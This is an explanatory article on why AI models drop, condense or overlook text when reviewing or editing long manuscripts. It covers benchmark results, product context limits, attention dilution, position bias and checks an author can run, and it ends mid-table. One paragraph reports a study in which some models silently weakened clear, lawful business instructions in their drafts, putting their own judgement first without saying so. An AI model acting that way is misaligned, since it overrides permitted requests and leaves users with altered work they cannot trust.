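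GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse on edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying material, and slightly better on edits that mainly changed strings of characters. Its average score for one round trip was 94.0% when an edit required one kind of operation and 82.6% when it required five. Harder edits may simply need more operations, but the difference is large enough that it is risky to ask a model to "reorder the chapters, change the tense and cut the repetitions" in a single request.

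DELEGATE-52 excludes edits like "make this chapter livelier" because there is no unique way to undo them. It therefore measures whether a model preserves content when making a precisely specified change, not whether the change improves the writing.

### What Microsoft says about the results

The study drew so much attention that Microsoft published a clarification. Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of where long delegated work breaks down, not a measure of how useful the models are. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions. It also says the tools in the experiment were too simple to represent commercial products, which may check their own work, use task-specific software, or ask a person to approve changes.

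These limits on the conclusions are fair. An author who reads every change before asking for the next would catch some errors before they accumulated, and the test had no such review. But Microsoft gives no figures for how much the safeguards in commercial products help. The test was also easier than editing a book in one respect, because even the longest documents in the length experiment were about a twelfth as long as a 90,000-word novel.

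The tested models are also no longer the newest, and scores on this test had been rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after ten round trips, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. Current models would probably keep more, perhaps much more, but as with reviews, a higher average wouldn't show that the gap between short and long documents had closed.

A stronger model can also make unwanted changes for reasons other than carelessness. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as writing up payment terms the parties had already negotiated. AlShikh counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions in its draft without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. AlShikh objected to 65 of the Claude models'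 changes, and in about three quarters of those cases the model acknowledged substituting its own judgement.

These requests were for new drafts, and AlShikh didn't vary their length, so his figures can't be compared with the losses in DELEGATE-52. His figures do show that silent changes persist in some of the most capable models. A clause that the model softened on purpose is as much of a problem for an author as one it garbled by accident, and may be harder to spot because it reads well.

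### Too few changes or too many

A model can also fail by changing too little, which a round trip can't detect. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) studies a task closer to copy-editing, in which models correct mistakes in a machine translation. The researchers grouped the documents into short, medium and long ones and measured how much two models changed them.

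GPT-4o-mini made fewer changes as the documents grew. Its editing score fell from 2.35 for short documents to 1.24 for long ones, and it often returned the translation unchanged. LLaMA3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, made more changes, and its score rose from 34.11 to 51.62. Some of its outputs were complete rewrites or had nothing to do with the original. These extreme cases were about equally common at every length, but much more common when the model received the whole document as context.

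Neither trend is a measure of quality by itself, because a good translation may need few corrections. But there is no obvious reason why long translations should need only half as much correction as short ones, so GPT-4o-mini probably left more mistakes in them. Both models are small and old, and a current one may show neither trend. An author can check for both problems by counting the changes in each chapter. If a model makes forty corrections in chapter 1 and two in chapter 20, it probably missed mistakes in chapter 20.

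### Drafting a passage from a long text

Writers also ask models to add text that depends on the rest of a manuscript, such as an abstract. In *AcademicEval*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) removed the title, abstract, introduction or review of related work from scientific papers and had models write the missing section from what was left. For the first three, the input was about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens. They then lengthened it to about 30,000 by adding two other papers from the same field as examples.

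They had another model, Mixtral-8x22B, compare each new section with the authors' original. The table shows how often Mixtral preferred the new section, first with the paper alone and then with the two randomly chosen examples added.

| Section | Qwen 1.5 72B | Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 63.2% → 54.5% | 43.1% → 45.6% | 72.0% → 62.5% |
| Abstract | 77.0% → 72.7% | 70.0% → 66.1% | 61.1% → 41.2% |
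| Introduction | 79.3% → 70.3% | 61.5% → 60.1% | 58.0% → 56.9% |

The share fell in eight of the nine comparisons, although one might expect examples of good abstracts to help. The judge may be unreliable, since it chose Qwen's abstracts over the authors' own three times out of four. A separate measure of how close the new section is in meaning to the original also fell in eight of nine comparisons, but by at most 1.2 points out of 100.

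Qwen's loss of 1.2 points on abstracts is larger than it sounds, because even large differences in quality change the scores by only a few points. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models only a paper's title, the scores for their abstracts fell by just 5.0 and 5.5 points. Qwen's loss was more than a fifth of that, even though those models had almost no paper to work from. Hermes gained 0.4 points on the same task, so the effect varied a good deal between models.

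The additional text came from other documents, like the unrelated files in DELEGATE-52, and a longer manuscript might affect a draft differently. All three models are also several generations old, with context windows of only 32,000 tokens. Inputs of 30,000 tokens nearly filled those windows, and Zhang and colleagues cut off whatever didn't fit, so in some cases a model may have written a worse abstract because it didn't receive the full input.

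## Making sure the whole text goes in and comes out

A model may review a manuscript poorly or damage it while editing simply because it never received the whole text or couldn't return all of it. In a study by Teo and colleagues, one of the programs tested cut its papers short. Commercial products have limits too, and some give no warning when a text exceeds them.

Suppose the 90,000-word novel has 30 chapters, each 3,000 words long, or about 4,000 tokens.

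### Text cut off at a limit

LibreChat, a chat program that works with many companies' models, by default keeps the first 100,000 tokens of each file and drops the rest "without warning", according to its documentation page *Upload Files as Text*. The novel would lose chapters 26 to 30.

A model may read only part of a file that uploads successfully. ChatGPT accepts documents of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. But in September 2026 its faster "instant" models had a context window of only 27,000 tokens on the free plan and 54,000 on the Plus plan, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*. Even the Plus window has room for only 13 chapters, and the reply has to fit in it too.

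The limit can be much lower for people who run a model on their own computer. Ollama is a popular program for doing this, and its *Context length* guide gives a default window of 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 gibibytes of memory. A single chapter would fill that window. The user can raise the limit if the computer has enough memory, and the command `ollama ps` shows the current setting.

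Microsoft's Copilot sometimes uses only the beginning of a document, according to Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*. In *Copilot in Word*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Dennis (2026) described this happening with a 65,000-word document. Copilot gave no warning, and he noticed only because its answers left out part of the text. When he asked why, Copilot answered that Word limited how much text it would send at once. This explanation is uncertain because models can be wrong about the software around them. Another user reported that Copilot could process only the first half of a document that it had handled without trouble for six weeks. Limits can change, so an earlier check may no longer hold.

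The beginning can also go missing. Programs built on OpenAI's models can use an "auto" truncation setting, which drops the oldest items when a conversation exceeds the window. Under the default setting, the request fails with an error instead. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the "auto" setting cut anything above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, although the models' windows were much larger. If a writer had pasted in the novel chapter by chapter, the model would have lost the first 12 chapters.

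A review with detailed comments up to chapter 8 and none after it suggests that the text was cut off there. A complaint that the murder is never solved, when the inspector solves it in chapter 29, also suggests that the model didn't receive the whole book. But the model may have said little about later chapters because it kept its reply short. Asking it to quote the last sentence of the book helps to check whether the ending was included.

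Some products do warn the user. The Gemini app may display "Your uploads may be too large for the best results", and Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* says that the response may miss details or connections in that case. Grammarly states a limit of 100,000 characters for documents uploaded to its editor, about a fifth of the novel. These limits are inconvenient, but they do less harm than undisclosed ones because the writer knows about them.

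### Files searched instead of read

When a file is too long for the model's context window, a product may use file search. Software stores the text in an index, looks for passages that match the user's question, and gives the model only those.

OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* described a mixture of the two methods in mid-2026. ChatGPT Enterprise put the first 110,000 tokens of a single document into the window and made the rest available only through search. With the novel, the model would read up to the middle of chapter 28 and see the ending only if a search found it.

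With several files, the software first divided 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divided another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file remained. If the novelist also uploads an earlier draft of the same length for comparison, each draft gets 27,500 tokens in each step, or 55,000 in total, which is less than half its length. If the novelist instead uploads the 30 chapters as separate files in one request, each chapter gets only about 3,670 of its 4,000 tokens, and the 30 small gaps are harder to notice than a missing ending.

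According to OpenAI, this method works well for specific questions but can work poorly for summarising very large documents or comparing several large files. Its GPT-series models made one search per request, and its o-series models usually made two or three. A search for "car" might find both the sale and the later drive, but nothing in a general request for a review would prompt that search.

Claude has a similar feature for projects, which are collections of files that a user can discuss in many conversations. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, a project switches to file search automatically when its contents approach the window limit, and it can then hold up to ten times as much. Anthropic says response quality stays the same but gives no measurements. That may be true for specific questions, but it is hard to believe for a full review, given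 the weaknesses OpenAI admits in its own system.

Claude shows an indicator when a project is using file search. In other products, a review that covers a few scenes in detail but skips the chapters between them is a likely sign of file search.

### Earlier messages replaced by a summary

A manuscript that fitted at the start of a conversation may not stay in the window. A million-token window holds the original novel and about seven full rewrites. If a paid user has turned on code execution, Claude summarises earlier messages when the conversation approaches the limit. The user may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". The complete history remains stored and Claude can refer back to it, but the full text is no longer in the window at every step.

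Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this process compaction, and Anthropic also offers it to developers. OpenAI lets developers set the number of tokens at which compaction begins, so a writing tool built on these models may summarise a conversation at a point the writer doesn't know about.

A summary of the manuscript may include the fact that Marta is now the heroine's cousin, but a model can't use it to correct the commas in chapter 2. One sign that a model is working from a summary is that its quotations keep the meaning of the text but change the wording. Another is that it stops following an early instruction, such as to leave the dialect spellings alone. The safest response is to start a new conversation with the current version of the text and all the instructions.

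### Footnotes, tables and images lost in conversion

Products often extract the text of a file before giving it to a model, which can remove parts of a manuscript whatever its length. Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for asking questions about a collection of documents, accepts up to 500,000 words per source but doesn't import footnotes or comments from Google files, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*. A historian who imports a book from a Google file may get feedback that its claims lack sources, when all the sources are in the footnotes.

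Images can be lost too. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses charts and pictures in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in longer ones, so it would see none of the figures in a 101-page thesis. Claude receives only the text of Word documents and other formats, whatever their length, so it would also miss a table pasted in as a picture.

If the model asks for something already in the manuscript, such as a sample size that appears in the first table, the file conversion may have dropped it. The author can check by asking the model to quote a footnote, a number from a table and a label from a chart.

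### Replies that stop early or come back shorter

Even if the model has the whole text, it may be unable to return it all in one reply. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning counts towards the 128,000-token limit on a reply, so a full rewrite of the novel would leave only about 8,000 tokens for reasoning. At 150,000 tokens, the upper end of Google's estimate, the novel wouldn't fit.

A reply that hits the length limit breaks off, often mid-sentence, so the author will probably notice. It is harder for the author to tell that a model has reached the end of the text but condensed it along the way. Two research groups studied how well earlier models could write at length.

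*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write long texts with many parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a plan for each floor of a 100-storey building. The shorter tasks called for about 16,000 tokens and the longer ones about 32,000.

| Model | Parts completed, 16,000-token tasks | Parts completed, 32,000-token tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | not tested |
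| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | not tested |

Of the 11 models that attempted both lengths, 10 completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. Length may not be the only reason, because the longer tasks also had many more parts. The longer diary, for instance, had daily entries instead of weekly ones.

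Some models stopped after the first part. GPT-4o often identified the task as needing a long answer but supplied only a few examples. It completed far less than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B completed less than its 8B version, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more thorough. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the parts but followed only 33.4% of the specific instructions, such as putting a gym on the 34th floor.

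In 2025 Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *LIFEBENCH*, asked 26 models for texts of a stated length, from 16 to 8,192 words. They first computed the deviation *d*, the difference between the actual and requested word counts divided by the requested count. The score was then:

- 100 × *e*^(5*d*) if the text was too short
- 100 × *e*^(−2*d*) if it was too long

A text that is 20% too short therefore scores 37, and one that is 20% too long scores 67. When asked for an exact length, only o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 60 or more. For texts of 4,096 words or longer, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score for a text about 18% too short or 46% too long. The score also fell by 13.6 points when the input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words.

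Zhang and colleagues also asked models for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as a model could produce if its limit was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their replies, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped far below their advertised maximum, so the output limit didn't cause the shortfall. Some wrongly replied that they couldn't do the task.

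Both tests mostly measured new writing. A model editing a chapter has the original to follow, which should make it easier to keep the length. The tests also used old models, none of them from 2026. GPT-4o could write at most about 16,000 tokens in a reply, an eighth of what Anthropic now allows. Newer models probably leave out less, since Claude Opus 4.6 deleted far less content than GPT-4o in DELEGATE-52.

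If a model is asked to lightly edit a 3,000-word chapter and returns 2,400 words, it has almost certainly condensed the text. The author should count the words with a word processor rather than ask the model. When Zhang and colleagues had models report the length of their own texts, the models tended to overestimate the length of long texts that had come out too short.

### A test with marker sentences

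An author can test for most of these failures in about half an hour, using a copy of the manuscript:

1. Write a marker sentence for each chapter. All of them should begin with the same unusual phrase and continue with something that the model can't guess, such as "Lantern note: the blue kettle cost 417 francs." The objects and numbers should follow no pattern.
2. Put one marker near the end of each chapter, and add extra ones to a footnote and a table. Keep a list in a separate file.
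3. Give the copy to the model exactly as you would for the real job, with the same product, plan and file format.
4. Ask for every lantern note, word for word and in order, with its chapter number. Tell the model to report a missing note instead of guessing.
5. Compare the answer with the list.

The pattern of missing markers points to the cause:

| Missing markers | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Last chapters | The software cut off the file at a limit |
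| First chapters | The software dropped or summarised the oldest messages |
| Scattered chapters | The product used file search, or the model overlooked them |
| Only the footnote or table | The software lost them in conversion |

To test for summarised history, repeat the question late in a long working conversation, when the early chapters are most likely to have gone.

A product can pass this test without giving the model the whole book, because a search for "lantern note" may find every marker. When Dennis opened his document in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app, it found a line of dialogue near the end, but the steps on the screen showed that it had searched for those words. A good second test is to ask for the last sentence of every chapter, since those sentences share no phrase to search for. Even perfect answers to both tests show only that the model could reach the text, because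 a model can repeat a sentence and still fail to use it when judging the book.

The corresponding check for an edit is to compare each chapter's word count before and after. A large cut may barely change the total for the book. If one chapter loses 600 words and each of the other 29 gains 20, the total falls by only 20 words. The author should also check that the first and last paragraphs of each chapter are still there.

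## Why models miss passages in a long text

A model can have the whole manuscript in its context window and still miss the passage it needs. The two most studied causes are the position effect and attention dilution. The position effect means that how well a model uses a passage depends on where the passage is in the input. Attention dilution means that a relevant passage gets less weight as the amount of other text grows. If the heroine sells her car in chapter 4 but drives it in chapter 22, a model may overlook the sale because of chapter 4's position, because the model's attention is spread over 29 other chapters, or both.

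### The U-shaped curve

Position effects became widely known through *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which moved the same passage to different places in the input and measured how often models could still use it. The study used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answered it. The model received that paragraph together with 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. A reply counted as correct if it included an accepted answer.

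These are the results with 20 passages:

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

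GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, then partly recovered as the answer moved towards the last passage. With the answer in the middle, the model did slightly worse than when it answered from memory without any passages.

Claude 1.3's score varied by only about 4 points with the position of the answer, and LongChat's barely recovered when the answer was at the end. But even Claude's best score with 20 passages was 16 points below its score with the right passage alone. Position can't explain that 16-point gap, because the extra passages lowered its score wherever the answer was.

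The 20 passages totaled about 2,900 tokens, less than one chapter of the example novel, so a position effect can appear in a short essay as well as in a book.

Liu and colleagues also tested possible remedies. Models with larger context windows did no better than their smaller-window versions on inputs that fitted both. Repeating the question before and after the text had mixed results. In one test, the model received a list of 300 pairs of random identifiers and, given one identifier, had to return its partner. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo found the right partner only 45.6% of the time in its worst condition, but every time when the question came both before and after the list.

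The likely reason is that as a model processes each word, it can attend only to that word and the text before it. If the question comes last, the model has to process the whole list without knowing what to look for. But repeating the question made little difference in the Wikipedia test, where the model had to recognise an answer instead of matching a string of characters. An author can easily put the review instructions both before and after the manuscript, but this is unlikely to remove the position effect.

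The position where models do worst varies. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of the novel, and placed the answer at six different depths. Most models did best when the answer was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with an answer in the middle than with one at the start.

### Why position matters

One cause is causal masking, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a three-token text, information from the first token can reach the third directly and also through the second, which has already taken in some of it. Each additional layer creates more of these indirect routes, and the earliest tokens gain the most influence from them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first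 token ends up with nearly all the influence if there are enough layers.

Real models don't go that far because their residual connections add each layer's result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The last token therefore keeps much of its own content, which favours the end of the text. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) combined both effects in a simple model where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table uses his formula to show how much each of three tokens contributes to the last token's final vector. In the right-hand column, each layer keeps half of the old vector.

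| Layers | First / middle / last token, attention only | First / middle / last token, with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

When a model uses attention alone, influence concentrates on the tokens at the start of the text. Adding residual connections can make influence U-shaped, with tokens at the start and end having more influence than those in the middle. Two layers are enough to produce this pattern, even in an untrained network where no token is more relevant than another.

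Chowdhury found the same U shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and a 24-layer Qwen2 model. In the Qwen2 model, he measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions influenced the last one. After training, the large U remained, with spikes where one document ended and another began, and a smaller U between each pair of boundaries. A model might therefore neglect the middle of each chapter as well as the middle of the book. But Chowdhury measured influence inside small models, not their accuracy, and he doesn't claim that training can never overcome the bias.

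Position encodings can add to a model's bias towards the end of a text. Attention scores alone don't depend on the order of the tokens, so developers add position information. RoPE, a common method, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues showed that this lowers the weight on distant tokens within a layer, while causal masking increases the influence of earlier tokens across layers.

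Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined causal masking, residual connections and position encodings in one theory. They compared its predictions with the measured influence of each position in 30 model-dataset pairs. The average distance between the predicted and measured curves was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone. The curves were often U-shaped, but the theory also allows other shapes.

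Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from an untrained network made almost no difference to the U-shaped curve. Queries and keys are random there, and a rotated random vector is still random. Training can give the rotation an effect, so his result doesn't contradict Herasimchyk and colleagues.

Models also tend to put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) credits Xiao and colleagues with describing these "attention sinks" in 2023. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. The weights in each head must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn to use the sink to avoid over-mixing, in which the vectors of different tokens blend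 too much.

An attention sink puts a large weight on the first token, but that token's value vector is unusually small, so it adds little to the result. The large weight therefore doesn't mean that the model reads the opening of chapter 1 with special care. It does leave less weight for all the other tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a sink that takes half the weight does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the remaining half is spread over more tokens.

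Training data may matter as much as design. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu and colleagues' paper, reports on GPT-2 models trained on memory tasks. Models that had to recall only the latest items of a list did best on items near the end. When they also had to learn to recall whole lists, their accuracy curve became more U-shaped. Ordinary text might train both kinds of recall, since predicting the next word usually depends on the last few sentences but sometimes on something much earlier.

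Wu and colleagues trained very small networks to find the right item among eight. Accuracy was U-shaped, higher at the start and end than in the middle, only when the right item in the training examples was always first or last. When its position was random, there was no U, although deeper networks were still biased toward early items.

This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shaped curve before any training, but he measured influence and they measured accuracy after training. The design probably gives a model an initial bias that training can strengthen or weaken. Liu and colleagues' Llama 2 results fit this explanation. The smallest version favoured only the end of the input, while the two larger ones had U-shaped curves. An author therefore can't tell from a model's general design which chapters it will neglect.

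### How more text dilutes attention

Dilution follows from the softmax function, which makes all the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, of which one is relevant. That token has the score *s* + *d*, and the other *n* − 1 tokens all have the score *s*, so *d* is the relevant token's advantage. Its weight is:

*e*ˢ⁺ᵈ / (*e*ˢ⁺ᵈ + (*n* − 1)*e*ˢ) = *e*ᵈ / (*e*ᵈ + *n* − 1)

The common factor *e*ˢ cancels out, so only the advantage *d* and the number of tokens matter. If *d* is 8, *e*ᵈ is about 2,981, so the relevant token gets as much weight as 2,981 others. It therefore outweighs all the other tokens combined in a text of 1,000 tokens, but not in one of 100,000.

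| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token if *d* = 8 | *d* needed for a weight of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 4,000 (one chapter) | 43% | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 120,000 (the novel) | 2.4% | 12.8 |

Solving the formula for *d* gives the advantage needed for a chosen weight *w*:

*d* = ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

The second term doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the advantage has to grow with the natural logarithm of *n*. Each tenfold increase in length requires the advantage to grow by ln 10, or about 2.3. Because the scores are exponents, adding 2.3 multiplies the relevant token's weight relative to each other token by ten. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same logarithmic rule and adds that ordinary training may not lead a model to meet it when relevant facts are rare. A longer text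 also has more tokens that might get a high score by chance.

In a real manuscript, the other tokens' scores vary, and the few tokens that closely resemble the relevant one take most of the attention it loses. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if *m* other tokens score at most *Δ* below the relevant one, the relevant token's attention weight can't exceed 1 / (1 + *me*⁻ᐞ).

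For *Δ* = 1, the limit is 1 / (1 + *m*/*e*), where *e* is about 2.72. Suppose one token records the sale of the car, and other mentions of the car each score 1 point lower. With 5 such mentions, the token's weight is at most 35%. With 50, it is at most 5%, even if the rest of the novel gets no weight. A fact about something that appears on every other page may therefore be harder to find than a fact about something rare.

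The formula leaves out a great deal, so a weight of 3% doesn't mean a 3% chance of finding the passage:

- A large model has many heads in each of its layers. One head may focus on the right passage when the others don't, and later layers can pass on what it found.
- A relevant passage usually has more than one token. If all 27 tokens of a 20-word sentence had an advantage of 8, they would together get about 45% of the weight in a text of 100,000 tokens.
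- Training can teach a model to give relevant tokens a larger advantage, and developers can sharpen attention by multiplying all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

That factor is hard to choose because the right amount of sharpening depends on how many competitors score close to the top, according to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026). Attention doesn't distinguish between them if it is sharpened too little, but too much sharpening concentrates it on very few tokens, which is a problem when the model needs several passages at once.

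### Dilution in working models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026) measured dilution inside a small model. They trained it to read a collection of short documents and give the code number of the one that best answered a query. They then enlarged the collection from about 45,000 tokens to about a million. The table shows the results for MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. The third column gives the right document's share of the output of one late attention layer, and the last shows how well a conventional search program did on the same task.

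| Documents | Model picks the right one | Right document's share of attention output | Search program picks the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had largely replaced material from the right one. Some heads still picked out the right document when the model's answer was wrong. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the queries, but the model gave the right code for only 18.8%.

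Dilution is only one reason for the fall. The search program compares each document with the query separately, so the documents don't compete for attention, but its accuracy also fell, to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that look like the right answer. Another reason is that the researchers trained the model on collections of only 256 documents, far fewer than in the largest test.

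The results for HotpotQA, another set of questions, are better evidence for dilution. With 10,000 documents, the search program still found the right one 79.5% of the time, while the model found it 0.5% of the time. A version of the model that multiplied its attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents reached 56.8%. Because changing the scores helped so much, dilution seems to have caused much of the loss.

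Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the MS MARCO task to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, without special training. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. The search program did only slightly better on the largest collection, which suggests that finding one document among many similar ones is hard in itself. The result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from dilution.

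In a test closer to reviewing, Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line logical error in computer code and asked models to find and fix it. The error stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply as the code around it grew from 5 lines to as many as 10,000. The same happened when the models looked for one faulty transaction in a bank log that grew from 25 to 500 entries.

In a test of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning before answering helped with short inputs, but the benefit nearly disappeared with long ones. The size of this loss may be different in leading models. Each reasoning token depends on the same attention calculation as the answer, so more reasoning can't recover a faulty line if none of those tokens gives it much weight. This may be one reason greater effort didn't reliably help models find contradictions in stories.

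### What current models can find

The leading models now do very well when a question makes clear what to look for. The simplest test is the "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask for it. The lantern notes test works the same way. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026, in *MWE-ECL*) asked eight models to identify a scene described at the start of the input, with up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral text after it. The models were right 98.9% to 100% of the time on the cases the researchers analysed most closely.

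This was an easy version of the task because the passage was at the very start, the rest of the text didn't resemble it, and the models only had to choose between two answers.

A fact's position in the text still matters under less favourable conditions. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. One of the tests, BABILong, hides simple facts in long passages of unrelated text. The paper used inputs of about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and compared accuracy by which fifth of the input held the relevant sentence. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%.

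DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the eight models that almost always identified the scene at the start of a much longer input. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score on an easy retrieval test and still show a U-shaped curve on another test. The curve combines all three input lengths, so it doesn't show whether the dip gets deeper as the text grows.

Attention can match a passage to a question more easily when the two share words, as they do in many needle tests. NoLiMa, a test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, largely removes this overlap. In the novel, a comparable question would be "Which character has been to Egypt?" when the only evidence is a photograph of Marta beside the Sphinx. The model has to connect the Sphinx with Egypt before it can recognise the passage as relevant. On a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa, Duan and colleagues found that all three models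 became less accurate as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Many cross-passage problems in a manuscript also require such connections, because the conflicting passages may share no important words.

RULER, a widely used set of artificial long-text tests, can also overstate how well a model handles long texts. MSA-4B, a model built for very long inputs, scored almost perfectly on RULER's needle tests. But when Gollapudi and colleagues gave it the 10,000 MS MARCO documents, it picked the right one only 16.0% of the time.

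MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, is harder because the text contains several similar passages. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a model receives a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs repeatedly and has to retrieve one of the replies, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. Finding one mention of the car among many is a similar task.

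The scores that AI companies report for their own models on the version with eight similar items have risen quickly. The software developer Simon Willison reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, and AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reported the others, which come from Anthropic.

| Model | Length of input, in tokens | MRCR score, eight items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100% |
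| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 million | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |

The two companies may have run the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain a lead as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The model got a perfect score on inputs at least twice as long as the novel. Dilution evidently doesn't prevent a leading model from finding one of several similar passages when the request specifies which one.

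Cheaper models may be much worse at finding passages in a long text. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, and GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work but scored only 41.3% on MRCR, a test of retrieval from long texts, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. An author who switches to a cheaper model because it edits single pages well could end up with one that is much worse at finding things in the whole book.

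As with other retrieval scores, a high MRCR score doesn't show that the model will look for the sale of the car when the author asks only for a general review.

### Testing for a position effect in a review

If a model retrieves information less accurately from the middle of a long text than from the start or end, it should also make fewer comments about the middle of a manuscript. This is a prediction from the retrieval tests, which didn't measure where review comments fall. The simplest check is to count the correct comments on each chapter.

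An uneven count doesn't prove a position effect. The opening chapters may have more problems, or the model may have kept its reply short and stopped commenting after a while. Changing only the text's position, as Liu and colleagues did, can separate these explanations.

For the 30-chapter novel, the test could run as follows:

1. Divide the book into three blocks, with chapters 1–10 in block A, 11–20 in block B and 21–30 in block C.
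2. Make three copies, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each block then stands once at the start, once in the middle and once at the end. Keep the original chapter numbers.
3. Give each copy to the model in a new conversation, with the same instructions. Explain that the blocks are out of order on purpose, and ask only for local problems, since moving the chapters would create false contradictions in the plot.
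4. Check the comments and count the correct ones for each block.

Suppose the counts are:

| Order | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A: 14 | B: 6 | C: 9 |
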